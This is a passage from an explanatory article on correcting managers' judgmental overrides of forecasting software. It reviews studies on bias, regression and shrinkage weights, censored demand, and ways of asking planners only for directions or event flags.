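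After a big loss, experts were more likely to make another very large adjustment, and to make it in the direction that had just failed. The researchers' fitted equation implies that a small adjustment had about a 50% chance of following the direction of the last error in normal months, but about a 30% chance after a big loss. A big loss was followed by another 33% of the time, while other adjustments were followed by a big loss 23% of the time. In the month after a big loss, the experts' forecasts were 12% to 16% less accurate than the model's, but after other adjustments they were 1.7% more accurate.

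The researchers concluded that the experts were probably acting on unreliable information, or misreading it, and sticking to their view when sales contradicted it. They also considered whether the experts were adding a safety margin, since running out of a drug is worse than having too much of it. But 42% of adjustments were downward, and a lasting preference for extra stock should lead to steady, moderate increases rather than occasional huge ones. Another possibility was that an event the experts expected had come late. The model should then have made unusually large errors when the event happened, but after two big losses in a row its errors were smaller than usual.

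They reached this conclusion by elimination, and their measure may account for part of the pattern. The measure divides by the model's error, so even a modest adjustment counts as a big loss when the model was almost right. A manager who habitually adjusts the forecasts for a product that the model predicts well will have one big loss after another, even if she isn't reacting to any of them. An analyst looking for this bias should therefore compare months within the same product and check that the adjustments themselves get larger after a big loss.

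### Vivid but irrelevant details

True information can mislead a forecaster. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal asked management students to forecast sales of 12 products that were about to go on promotion. The students were told that promotions raised sales by 50% on average, and they saw a baseline forecast that excluded the promotion. They also saw up to four reasons why a promotion might do better or worse than average, such as a celebrity endorsement that had fallen through, but these reasons had no effect on the simulated sales.

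The best forecast for every product was therefore an increase of about 50%, but the median forecast of the 112 students in the analysis was only 30%. The irrelevant reasons also affected their forecasts, which were about 10% lower when all four were unfavourable than when all four were favourable.

The students couldn't have known that the reasons were worthless, and a real endorsement may well affect sales. But they had no evidence of how large any effect would be, and the 50% average might already include promotions with celebrities. The low median probably has a different cause. Students seem to have placed their forecasts between the baseline and sales in the last promotion, much as people average their own forecast with an algorithm's.

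These upward adjustments were too small, even though upward adjustments in company records make forecasts worse more often than downward ones do. A model that had learned to shrink every upward adjustment would have made the students' forecasts less accurate. In company data, an analyst can check whether a manager's adjustments vary with the reasons the manager enters while the model's errors do not.

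### Exceptions to a hiring test

Hiring managers may overrate their own judgment or favour applicants who resemble them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. These differences are substantial, since the median worker left after 99 days.

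The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who make more exceptions should end up with better workers if they make them only when they know something the test missed, and with worse workers if they are biased or mistaken. Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for their applicants' ratings.

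The researchers could measure output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and among these they found no sign that exceptions increased it. These data don't support the idea that managers were looking for productive workers rather than loyal ones.

The study's data don't include job offers, so if a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager hired a yellow one instead, the hire looks like an exception. One comparison partly addresses this weakness. According to the trade publication Carrier Management, green applicants whom managers had passed over but hired later stayed about 8% longer than the yellows hired before them. These greens were evidently willing to work at the company, though some may have refused an earlier offer.

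The study can't separate favouritism from overconfidence, because either would produce more exceptions and worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the journal version, says only that managers often overrule the test because they are "biased or mistaken". A company that wants to change its managers' behaviour needs to know which is the cause, because showing managers how their past exceptions turned out might correct overconfidence but won't help if they knowingly prefer people like themselves.

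### Mistaken beliefs and different aims

So far, "bias" has covered both mistaken beliefs and aims other than predicting sales. The same recorded entry of 150 could come from a manager who expects 150 sales when she should expect 124, or from one who correctly expects 124 but enters 150 to avoid running out.

The second manager may be entirely right. Suppose the shop loses 9 euros whenever it turns a customer away and 1 euro for every unit left over. The standard rule for ordering stock is to choose the quantity that will cover demand with probability

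cost of a lost sale / (cost of a lost sale + cost of a leftover unit) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 124 and a standard deviation of 20, the shop should order about 150 units. A model that treats the extra 26 as bias and cuts the order to 124 will leave the shop short about half the time. Petropoulos and colleagues mention that companies confuse order quantities with forecasts, for example by setting stock at two standard deviations above expected sales and recording the result as a forecast.

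The best solution is to ask for the forecast and the order separately. A company that has only old records can check whether the margin looks like a sensible precaution. It should be larger for products whose demand is uncertain and for those that are expensive to run out of. A manager who adds the same 20% to everything is more likely to be following a habit.

A manager's response to feedback can also help to distinguish inattention from a difference in aims. Zara's franchise managers followed the software's recommendations more often once the screen let them compare their revenue with last year's, although the changes to the screen did not affect their pay. This suggests inattention more than a fixed difference in aims, but the managers may also have taken the new figure as a sign of what head office wanted. In some cases, data on past decisions cannot settle the question, however much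 of it there is.

A company that finds a manager has a different aim still has to decide whether to accept that aim. It will probably want its model to learn that empty shelves are costly, but not that a manager likes to hire people who share her hobbies.

Before correcting for any of these biases, a developer should rule out other explanations for the same pattern:

| Bias | Trace in the data | What else could leave the same trace |
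|---|---|---|
| Constant weighting | Adjustments are the same share of P − F with or without special knowledge | A company rule that limits adjustments; private information of similar value in every case |
| Attention to stock and old routines | Price cuts follow the remaining stock, beyond what the recommendation already allows for | Storage costs, or a need to make room for the next season |
| Pressure from others | The direction of overrides depends on who owns the store, but the model's errors don't | Owners who are short of cash |
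| Persistence after a big loss | Large adjustments recur in the direction that just failed | A delayed event; a safety margin; a product the model forecasts unusually well |
| Irrelevant details | Adjustments vary with the reasons entered, but the model's errors don't | Reasons that do matter, but too rarely to show in a short record |
| Favouritism or overconfidence | Managers who make more exceptions hire people who leave sooner | Better-rated applicants who turned down offers; unusually weak applicants within a rating |

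## How can a model correct overrides once outcomes are known?

A company can correct its managers' overrides without knowing which bias affects them. Discounting overrides based on past outcomes can help whether a manager is an optimist, gives in to store owners or enters orders instead of forecasts. Correction methods range from a fixed rule that needs no records to models that learn a separate weight for each manager or shop.

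### Halving every adjustment

The simplest correction is to average the recommendation and the override:

corrected forecast = ½F + ½M = F + ½A

For the shop manager's 150, this gives 125, one unit more than the shop sold.

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, called this rule "50% model + 50% manager". They found that a combination of model and manager predicted better than either alone in all five business forecasting situations they studied. The combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single input, a 16% improvement.

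Averaging works partly because unrelated errors often cancel out. Suppose the model's errors and the manager's errors both have a standard deviation of 20. If they are unrelated, the variance of the average's error is (400 + 400) / 4 = 200, which is a standard deviation of about 14. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is about 19, so averaging helps little.

An override isn't independent of the recommendation, because the manager saw the software's forecast before she entered her own. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) points out that averaging the two therefore just halves her adjustment. That helps if managers overreact, but hurts if they already stay too close to the software's forecast.

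Even so, the rule doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Let D = Y − F, the adjustment that would have been perfect. Some weight w* gives the lowest average squared error for the forecast F + w × A, and any other weight w adds

(w − w*)² × average of A²

A weight of 0.5 is therefore better than accepting the override in full whenever w* is below 0.75, and better than ignoring it whenever w* is above 0.25. Halving the override is a reasonable start for a company with no records.

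### Estimating the weight from past overrides

A company that has kept F, M and Y can estimate the weight by regression:

1. For each past override, calculate the adjustment A and the perfect adjustment D.
2. Separate the upward adjustments from the downward ones.
3. For each direction, calculate w = Σ(A × D) / Σ(A²). This is the slope of the straight line through zero that best predicts D from A.
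4. Correct the next override to F + w × A, using the weight for its direction.

The following figures are illustrative.

| Direction | Past adjustments (A) | Perfect adjustments (D) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | +40, +20, +60 | +22, +9, +27 | 2,680 / 5,600 ≈ 0.48 |
| Downward | −20, −30, −10 | −18, −26, −9 | 1,230 / 1,400 ≈ 0.88 |

If the software forecasts 100 and the manager enters 150, the corrected forecast is 100 + 0.48 × 50 = 124. If she enters 80, it is 100 − 0.88 × 20, or about 82. A single weight for both directions would be 0.56, which would give 128 and 89, keeping too much of the increase and too little of the cut.

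A weight below 1 doesn't prove that a manager exaggerates, because noise also lowers it. Suppose her adjustments consist of accurate private information plus random error, with no bias at all. The best weight is then

w = var(information) / (var(information) + var(noise))

If both have a standard deviation of 20, the weight is 0.5. Halving her adjustments will still improve the forecasts, but it would be unfair to tell her that she overstates everything by a factor of two.

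A line through zero also can't describe a manager who adds 20 units to every forecast regardless of what she knows. The regression needs a constant to capture that habit, so it becomes D = c + w × A. If the rest of her adjustment is accurate, the fitted values will be c = −20 and w = 1.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an early version of the 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, tests this kind of correction on data from three manufacturers with monthly forecasts and a retailer with weekly ones. The fitted weights differed widely:

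| Companies | Weight on upward adjustments | Weight on downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Retailer | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The manufacturers' cuts needed almost no correction, but the retailer's increases should have been only about a quarter as large. One likely reason is that the retailer's staff often confused forecasts with decisions about how much to stock. About half of their increases were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales were below the software's forecast.

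The researchers estimated their models on roughly the first 80% of each company's data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error in the test period, after they removed the most extreme errors.

| Overrides | Software alone | Override accepted | Adjustment halved | Regression correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
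| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Regression improved on the managers' figures in every row. Halving helped only with upward adjustments, and it removed most of the benefit of the manufacturers' cuts. For the manufacturers' increases, though, the software alone would have done just as well on this measure. The median error was lower with the correction (18.9%) than with the software alone (21.0%), so a few very bad overrides probably account for the poor average.

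Part of the retailer's gain came from correcting the software's forecast as well as the managers' adjustments. The regression also put a weight on that forecast, which for the retailer was 0.86 for upward adjustments and 0.91 for downward ones. The software's forecast was less accurate than simply repeating the previous week's sales.

Adding inputs didn't reliably improve accuracy. A fuller model also used the most recent sales and the most recent forecast error. For the retailer's upward adjustments, its error was 27.8% on the data used to fit it, against 38.1% for the simpler model. In the test period, the fuller model did worse, with an error of 35.7% against 30.3%, evidently because it had learned patterns that didn't last.

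The researchers also tried discarding the smallest half of the adjustments, since small ones were more often in the wrong direction. This barely improved the results for upward adjustments, because the large ones were what reduced accuracy, and it made the results for downward adjustments worse. More recent evidence also favours correcting adjustments. In their 2024 pooled analysis, Fildes and colleagues found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts.

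### Discounting large adjustments more heavily

A straight line applies the same weight to an adjustment of 5 units as to one of 500. Davydenko and colleagues let that weight vary with the size of the adjustment. This required more data than any single product could supply, so they made the data from hundreds of products comparable and then pooled it.

They divided every adjustment and every error by η, the software's mean absolute error for that product. Suppose the software misses by an average of 12 units on one product and 600 on another. Adjustments of +24 and +1,200 then both have a scaled size of 2. Without this step, products with larger sales would dominate the regression.

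The next step is to predict the error that remains after the override, Y − M. If a is the scaled adjustment and e the scaled error, the researchers' curve is

e = β₁ × a^γ₁ for upward adjustments

e = β₂ × |a|^γ₂ for downward adjustments

The four parameters come from past data. The corrected forecast is M + η × e, where e is now the predicted value.

As an invented example, let β₁ = −0.3, γ₁ = 1.5 and η = 20. An upward adjustment of 20 units has a scaled size of 1 and a predicted error of −0.3, so the model reduces it by 6 units to 14. An upward adjustment of 80 units has a scaled size of 4 and a predicted error of −0.3 × 8 = −2.4, so the model reduces it by 48 units to 32. The weight on the adjustment is therefore 0.7 for the smaller one and 0.4 for the larger.

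With parameters like these, the curve would subtract more than the manager had added once the adjustment was large enough. Davydenko and colleagues therefore also propose a version in which the correction never exceeds the adjustment, so the corrected forecast approaches F for extremely large overrides. As an alternative to a formula, they estimated the typical error at each adjustment size from past adjustments of similar size, weighting the closest most heavily.

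They tested the power curve and this smoothing method at a distributor they call Company B, using 7,544 monthly records for 413 products. About 80% of the data went into fitting the corrections and the rest into testing them. The scaled errors in the test were:

| Forecast | Mean scaled error |
|---|---|
| Software | 0.97 |
| After managers' adjustments | 0.95 |
| After correction with the power curve | 0.84 |
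| After correction with smoothing | 0.83 |

This measure understates the managers' own contribution, which appears very small before the model's corrections. If a forecaster halves the software's error on one product and doubles it on another, her error ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average of 1.25 makes her look worse than the software, although the two changes are proportionally equal and opposite. Davydenko and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the logarithms of the ratios. By that measure, the managers' overrides cut the software's error by about 7%, and the corrected overrides cut it by about 16%.

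Percentage errors can mislead too. A forecast of 100 is off by 100% if sales are 50, but by 33% if sales are 150, so the same miss of 50 units counts three times as much when the forecast is too high. At the other distributor in the study, upward adjustments seemed to make no difference to the mean percentage error, but they reduced the scaled error from 0.97 to 0.92. The percentages for the manufacturers and the retailer above probably also exaggerate the harm from upward overrides.

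It is less clear that Company B needed a curve. Davydenko and colleagues mention that a straight line fitted to its data would have come very close to halving each adjustment, but they don't report how well that line predicted new sales. Their test shows that correcting overrides helped, but not how much of the gain depended on treating large and small adjustments differently.

### The adjustment as one input among many

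A company can feed a manager's adjustment into its forecasting model alongside past sales and other data, instead of correcting the override after she has made it. *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting* (Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden, 2017) compares this "integrative" approach with a "restrictive" one, in which the expert's figure replaces the model's forecast.

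De Baets (2016), in *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting*, describes the comparison at a European publisher that distributed magazines to 5,902 sales points. The publisher's software forecast each magazine's sales at every point and added them up, and an expert then adjusted the total. Under the restrictive approach, the company applied the expert's percentage change to every sales point. If she raised a total from 30,000 to 33,000, each got 10% more.

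The integrative approach used a separate equation for each sales point p:

predicted sales at p = terms for past sales at p + aₚ × M + bₚ × A

M is the expert's total, A is her adjustment to it, and aₚ and bₚ are weights learned from that sales point's history. If she tends to raise the forecast in good weather, the model can learn to send extra copies to a seaside kiosk but not to a village shop. No expert could make thousands of such adjustments by hand every week.

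The analysis covered 1,223 forecasts for regular magazine issues and "exceptional" ones, which came with an extra such as a DVD or a collectible.

| Measure | Software alone | Override applied | Adjustment as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, all magazines | 25.0% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Mean error, regular issues | 13.9% | 26.3% | 11.0% |
| Mean error, exceptional issues | 50.4% | 26.0% | 46.7% |
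| Profit, as a share of the maximum possible | 82.0% | 77.2% | 82.8% |

The integrative model was the most accurate overall and the most profitable. However, most of its advantage over the overrides came from undoing the damage they had done. It raised profit by only 0.8 points compared with the software alone.

The integrative model also did badly on exceptional issues, where the experts were most useful. They had nearly halved the software's error on these issues, but the model kept hardly any of that improvement. The experts changed almost 98% of all forecasts, and about 70% of the forecasts were for regular issues, where their changes did harm. The model probably learned from these to give the experts' adjustments little weight, even for exceptional issues such as a magazine that came with a DVD.

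The publisher knew in advance which issues were exceptional. If it had accepted the overrides for those and used the integrative model for the rest, the mean error would have been (373 × 26.0% + 850 × 11.0%) / 1,223, or about 15.6%. This rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it might do less well on new magazines. A company could also fit a separate weight for each type of product. De Baets suggests developing rules for when to use each approach.

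The value of judgment as an input also depends on how well the model performs without it. De Baets cites a study of a pharmaceutical company in which Franses and Legerstee found that adding expert judgment helped only where the statistical model performed poorly.

A machine-learning model can find such distinctions itself if its inputs include the type of product, the month and the manager's stated reason. But it needs more data, and it can easily learn a temporary pattern, as happened with the retailer's fuller regression. Other methods involve the manager's judgment more deeply in training. One is Human-Guided Learning, which *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* found more accurate than several established methods, including regression correction.

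Some overrides set a limit, however, and a model should not average a limit with its own recommendation. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station whose software recommends a price of $5.10 per gallon. The manager refuses to charge more than $5.00 because a station around the corner charges $4.80. A model that applies half of her adjustment will set a price of $5.05, which is still above her limit.

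Chen and colleagues analyse a scheme in which the final price is the lower of the algorithm's price and the manager's cap. They prove that the cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grow and the manager's rule doesn't improve with data. The cap can still help, even with plenty of data, if the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records. A company should therefore record whether each override is an estimate or a limit, so that it can discount estimates and test limits separately.

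### A weight for each manager

A company can fit a separate weight for each manager, but a manager with only three past overrides may look very good or very bad by luck.

Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each manager's estimate towards the group mean, and pulling harder when she has fewer records:

weight used = (n × own weight + m × group weight) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of her scored overrides. The constant m determines how many scored overrides she needs before her own results count as much as the group's. If all adjustments are of similar size, m is the variance of an estimate based on one override divided by the variance of the managers' true weights.

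Suppose the group's weight is 0.50, the managers' true weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, and an estimate from a single override has a standard deviation of 0.7. Then m = 0.7² / 0.2² = 0.49 / 0.04, or about 12.

| Manager | Scored overrides | Own weight | Weight after shrinkage | A new +50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 3 | 1.10 | 0.62 | +31 |
| Veteran | 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +37.5 |

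The newcomer has the better record so far but gets the lower weight. With three overrides, the estimate of her weight has a standard error of 0.7 / √3, or about 0.4, so a result of 1.10 could easily come from a manager whose true weight is near 0.6. The veteran's standard error is 0.09. Without shrinkage, the company would have increased the newcomer's +50 override to +55 based on three months of data.

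Even estimates from long records need some shrinkage. The bail judges discussed earlier had about 600 cases each, yet only about 70% of a judge's measured gap from the algorithm carried over to later cases. A court that weights judges' decisions using such records should shrink the measured gaps accordingly.

Neither Davydenko and colleagues nor the 2006 study of manufacturers and a retailer fitted weights to individual managers, so their results can't show how much a company would gain from doing so. At the four companies in the 2006 study, forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff set the final forecast in a meeting. A company that works this way has to record who proposed each adjustment before it can weight managers individually. It can use the same formula for departments, product groups or types of reason for an adjustment.

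### How many records, and how recent?

The three upward adjustments in the worked example fit their line unusually well. In real data, demand also moves for reasons that neither the manager nor the software could foresee. If those movements have a standard deviation of 30 units, the standard error of the weight is

30 / √Σ(A²) = 30 / √5,600 ≈ 0.40

The estimate of 0.48 is then compatible with any weight from about −0.3 to 1.3. With 100 overrides of similar size, the standard error falls to about 0.07 and the range narrows to between 0.34 and 0.62. Larger adjustments are more informative because they are easier to distinguish from random movements in demand.

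In the 2006 study, about 3% of the adjusted forecasts had errors above 250%, and the researchers removed them before fitting their regressions. Removing such cases keeps a mistyped figure from distorting the weight for everyone else. But the company still needs a way to handle extreme overrides when they arrive, for example by asking the manager to confirm them.

A precise estimate is of little use if the manager's behaviour has changed. Suppose the best weight for her overrides was 0.5 for 18 months, then rose to 0.9 after training. Six months later, a model that treats all 24 months equally will use a weight of about 0.6 and reduce an override of +50 to +30, when it should be +45. Using only recent records would correct the weight sooner but make the estimate less precise.

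New software changes the weight too, even if the managers stay the same. If the old software ignored promotions and the new software includes them, a manager who still adds 50 units for each promotion will count its effect twice. Managers may also respond to the correction itself, for example by exaggerating their overrides to offset the discount.

For these reasons, a company should test a correction on the latest months, as the 2006 study did, rather than on records picked at random from the whole period. Random selection would put old and new behaviour in both the training and test data, so an outdated weight could look reliable.

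### When the override changes the outcome

All these methods assume that Y would have been the same whatever the manager had entered. This assumption fails when the override determines how much a shop stocks, because the shop can't sell more than it has in stock.

Suppose the software forecasts 100 units in each of three months, the manager cuts each forecast to 60, and the shop stocks 60. Customers want 50, 70 and 90 units. Demand averages 70 units, which is 30 below the software's forecast, so the right weight for her 40-unit cuts is 30 / 40 = 0.75.

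Recorded sales, however, were 50, 60 and 60, which would put demand about 43 units below the forecast and give a weight of 1.08. If a shop never stocks more than the manager's reduced figure, sales can't exceed it, so the estimated weight for downward adjustments can never be below 1. Even a manager who cut forecasts at random would appear to have cut them too little.

Leaving out the months when the shop sold out makes the problem worse in this example. Only the month with sales of 50 remains, and the weight rises to 50 / 40 = 1.25. The sold-out months were the high-demand months, the ones that could have shown that the cuts were too deep.

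A better method, censored regression, treats a sold-out month as evidence that demand was at least 60. For each possible weight, it calculates the probability of the recorded sales in months with stock left over, and the probability that demand reached or exceeded the stock in sold-out months. It then chooses the weight that makes the whole record most likely. The company has to store stock levels along with F, M and Y, and the analyst has to assume a distribution for demand, usually a normal one.

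This problem could have inflated the weight of 0.99 for the manufacturers' downward adjustments, but it can't have been severe in every case. Sales exceeded the managers' reduced forecasts after about 53% of those adjustments, so the companies must often have stocked more than the managers forecast. In the worked example, sales were a little higher than the manager's figure after every downward adjustment, so stock must have exceeded the forecast there too.

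Upward adjustments become harder to judge once the company starts to act on the correction. If the manager enters 150 and the model reduces this to 124, the shop will stock 124. If 150 customers then come, the shop will record sales of 124, as if the model had been exactly right. A manager who has become more accurate could not prove it from sales alone. To check whether she has, the company could stock the full amount she enters in a random sample of shops or months and compare the results.

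## What should managers be asked to supply?

A company can also reduce bias before it enters the record by asking managers only for the part of the judgment they do well. When the shop manager types 150, she is judging whether next month's sales will differ from the forecast, in which direction and by how much. She may be right that a promotion will raise sales but wrong about the size of the increase. If the company asks her only about the promotion, her error about the size of the increase doesn't reach the model.

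| What the manager supplies | What she enters | What the software has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A full forecast | 150 | How much weight to give her figure |
| An adjustment | +50 | How much of the adjustment to let through |
| A direction | "Up" | The size of the change |
| An event | "Promotion" | The direction and size of the change |

### A forecast or an adjustment

A full forecast mixes the manager's private information with everything else that affects her figure, including any safety margin. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov point out that forecasters often add one. To produce a full forecast, the manager also has to repeat work the algorithm has already done, such as estimating the trend and seasonal effects.

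In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking for a "private information adjustment" instead. The manager says how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that she has but the algorithm doesn't use. They prove that this leads to more accurate predictions if people make random errors when they process the data they share with the algorithm.

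A simplified example shows why. Suppose the effect of the manager's private information on sales has variance 400. Her random errors in judging that effect have variance 100, and her random errors in reading the shared sales data have variance 300. Her private information adjustment contains only the errors in judging the effect. Her full forecast contains both kinds, and subtracting F from that forecast removes neither.

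If the algorithm applies the best discount weight, the variance it fails to explain is

V × N / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the information and N is the variance of the error mixed in with it. This gives 400 × 100 / 500 = 80 for the adjustment and 400 × 400 / 800 = 200 for the full forecast.

The adjustment's advantage over the forecast disappears if the manager reads the shared data exactly the same way every time, because the algorithm can learn a stable habit and correct for it. The advantage also shrinks if she is bad at judging her private information. If her errors in judging it had a variance of 1,000 instead of 100, the unexplained variance would be 286 for the adjustment and 306 for the forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found support for these predictions in experiments with students and online workers.

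An ordinary override box also produces an adjustment, but the manager may use it to average the forecast with her own guess, as people tend to do. The question therefore has to make clear that zero is the right answer when she has nothing to add. *Judgmental adjustments*, in the OTexts forecasting textbook, similarly recommends adjusting only for important information that the model lacks, because forecasters tend to see patterns in random variation.

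The manager also needs to know what the algorithm has already taken into account. Van Hove (2024), writing for practitioners, suggests showing planners an automated explanation of the forecast before they change it. SHAP values, a common kind of explanation, show how much each input raised or lowered a particular forecast. If the screen shows that the forecast already includes 18 extra units for the promotion, the manager is less likely to add the promotion's effect again. Van Hove also suggests having planners decide whether to change the forecast before they choose a direction and a size.

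### From one number to an order

Some managers can't explain what they know. A buyer may feel that a jacket will sell well without being able to say why. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, proposes a method called FIND that asks the manager for a single number and treats it as a signal. The software uses past forecasts to convert that number into a probability for each level of demand.

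Suppose that when the shop manager forecast about 150 units in the past, demand averaged 124 with a standard deviation of 20. As in the earlier ordering example, the software should order about 150 units if running out costs nine times as much as having a unit left over. If the costs are equal, it should order 124. The manager doesn't have to work out the safety margin herself. If she habitually includes one in her forecast, it will show up in her past forecasts.

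In Flicker's eight experiments, FIND outperformed the other ordering methods over a broad range of conditions. In four of them, participants received information about demand as images, colours or tones. FIND worked as well with these as with numbers, which suggests it can use impressions that would be hard to enter as a reason. But FIND needs a history of forecasts from before the company starts relying on it, and real managers' impressions may be less reliable than an experimenter's signals.

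### Only the direction

Planners are often better at choosing the direction of a change than its size. In *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), van der Staak and colleagues analysed more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. They found that planners accurately chose the direction of adjustments and the size of cuts, but not the size of increases. They used these results to design a method that involves planners as little as possible.

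To apply the finding, the software could accept cuts as entered but ask only for "up" when a planner expects higher sales, then add a typical increase. In the illustrative record from the previous section, the perfect upward adjustments were 22, 9 and 27 units, so "up" would add their average, about 19 units, to the next forecast.

Light-touch forecasting was about as accurate as more traditional methods, so its main benefit is the time it saves. In an online experiment, it reduced planning time by 38% compared with ordinary judgmental forecasting. Working planners may save a smaller share of their time, because they also have to find out about promotions and supply problems before they enter anything.

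This approach depends on planners getting the direction right. At the retailer in the 2006 study discussed earlier, about half of the increases were in the wrong direction, so an "up" from its planners would have been nearly useless. A company should check its records to see how often its own planners get the direction right before it stops asking them for the sizes of their adjustments.

### Only the event

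With Human-Guided Learning, the manager doesn't even state a direction. She tells the software that an event will happen, and the software estimates the effect from earlier events of the same kind:

1. The software produces its usual forecast, F.
2. The manager flags any special event she knows about, such as a promotion.
3. The algorithm compares past sales with past forecasts, both in periods with this flag and in periods without it.
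4. It adds the estimated effect of the event to the new forecast.
5. When the actual sales arrive, it estimates the effect again.

Suppose a manager believes a promotion will add 50 units. In three earlier promotions, sales beat the forecast by 22, 30 and 20 units, and in other months they matched it on average. The estimated effect of a promotion is the average of those three figures, 24 units, so a forecast of 100 becomes 124. The manager's estimate of 50 is not used in the calculation.

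With Integrative Judgment Learning, she also enters the +50. The algorithm learns how much weight to give her adjustments, much like the regression correction described earlier, so it keeps her distinctions between large and small events. If the learned weight is 0.5, her adjustments of +20 and +80 become +10 and +40, whereas Human-Guided Learning would add 24 units in both cases.

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) compared these two methods with four established ones in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*. They argue that people are good at noticing that something unusual is coming, but pay too little attention to how reliable their information is. An event with a 10% chance of adding 100 units should raise the forecast by 10. People tend to focus on the 100, whereas an algorithm can learn from past cases how much weight to give such warnings.

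The patent application *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), which includes the study, reports that 353 students each forecast demand for 30 periods. Demand rose by five units per period, with random variation of up to three units either way. Special events added another 35 to 47 units. Before each event, students received a message that it was coming and saw a probability distribution of its effect.

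The table shows the average error in ten periods with events, after the methods had time to learn. The researchers divided each error by the typical change in demand from one period to the next, and lower figures are better. P is a participant's own forecast, and E is 1 if there is an event and 0 otherwise. The algorithm re-estimates the α's for each participant in every period.

| Method | What the participant supplies | Final forecast | Scaled error |
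|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental Adjustment | A new forecast M, after seeing F | M | 0.38 |
| Quantitative Correction | A forecast P | P, corrected for the average past error | 0.56 |
| Forecast Combination | A forecast P, without seeing F | ½F + ½P | 0.43 |
| Input to Model-Building | An adjustment A, without seeing F | F + A | 0.49 |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | An adjustment A | α₀ + α₁F + α₂A | 0.31 |
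| Human-Guided Learning | An event | α₀ + α₁F + α₂E | 0.31 |

The most informative comparison is between Input to Model-Building and Integrative Judgment Learning. Participants supplied the same kind of adjustment in both, but error was 37% lower when the algorithm learned how much weight to give that adjustment.

However, the experiment favoured flags, because the software had the exact underlying trend and the events had similar effects. An algorithm that added 41 units for every event would have been off by at most six units.

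The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 95 participants, in which demand was noisier and events added between 35 and 95 units. All participants adjusted the software's forecast in the usual way, and the researchers then calculated what the two learning methods would have predicted from those adjustments. Both methods were again more accurate than the participants' adjusted forecasts, but Integrative Judgment Learning had a lower scaled error (0.47) than Human-Guided Learning (0.60). A University of Arkansas summary describes Human-Guided Learning as the most promising method, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

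Part of the difference may arise because the researchers counted any nonzero adjustment as a flag. If a participant added 2 units in an ordinary period and 60 before an event, Human-Guided Learning treated both as events, while Integrative Judgment Learning could still distinguish them. A system with a separate button for flagging events would avoid this problem.

### The test at a retailer

The researchers also tested the methods on data from a large retailer that had just introduced machine-learning forecasts. The data covered 30 weeks from February to September 2020, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Planners could change the forecast for each product in each store, but had to choose a main reason for each change. The ten options included discounted prices, store events and "phantom inventory", meaning stock that appears in the records but isn't in the shop.

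The researchers fitted a separate regression for each reason on data from the first ten weeks. They then compared the results across 73,121 combinations of product and store.

| Forecast | Scaled error | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1.02 | 60.1% |
| After planners' adjustments | 1.04 | 60.8% |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | 0.96 | 58.6% |
| Human-Guided Learning | 0.96 | 58.2% |

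The planners' adjustments made the forecasts slightly less accurate. When the researchers used the same adjustments as inputs, the scaled error was about 6% lower than for the software's forecasts alone and 8% lower than for the planners' adjusted forecasts.

Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than Integrative Judgment Learning when the reason for an adjustment was discounted prices or phantom inventory, which together accounted for about 73% of adjustments. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had more past cases to learn from. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they compared the methods separately for each of ten adjustment reasons, and the p-value for discounted prices was only 0.05. A result like that could easily arise by chance in one of ten comparisons.

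It is also unclear how much of the overall gain came from the planners. Both methods estimate a new constant and a new weight for the software's forecast, which could improve that forecast even if the planners knew nothing. Measuring the planners' contribution would require fitting the same regression without the adjustments or flags, and the researchers report no such comparison.

The patent application also describes a later version with a larger claimed gain, a percentage error 19.7% lower than that of the retailer's software. But this version also uses the previous week's sales as an input, with a regression weight of 0.43, about the same as the 0.41 for the software's forecast. Much of the gain may therefore have come from recent sales rather than from the planners' flags.

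All the retail results come from recalculating old decisions. The planners entered their adjustments knowing the company would use their figures, and they might behave differently if they could only flag an event. Very few of their adjustments were downward, so the study also provides little evidence about cuts, which planners in other studies judged well.

### What a flag leaves out

A flag can't help the first time a new kind of event happens, because the algorithm has no earlier cases to estimate its effect from. In the patent application's interviews with 21 managers and analysts in retail supply chains, a chief executive gave the example of the Suez Canal blockage, which nobody could have built into the model in advance. A manager who expects such an event to halve deliveries has to be able to enter a number.

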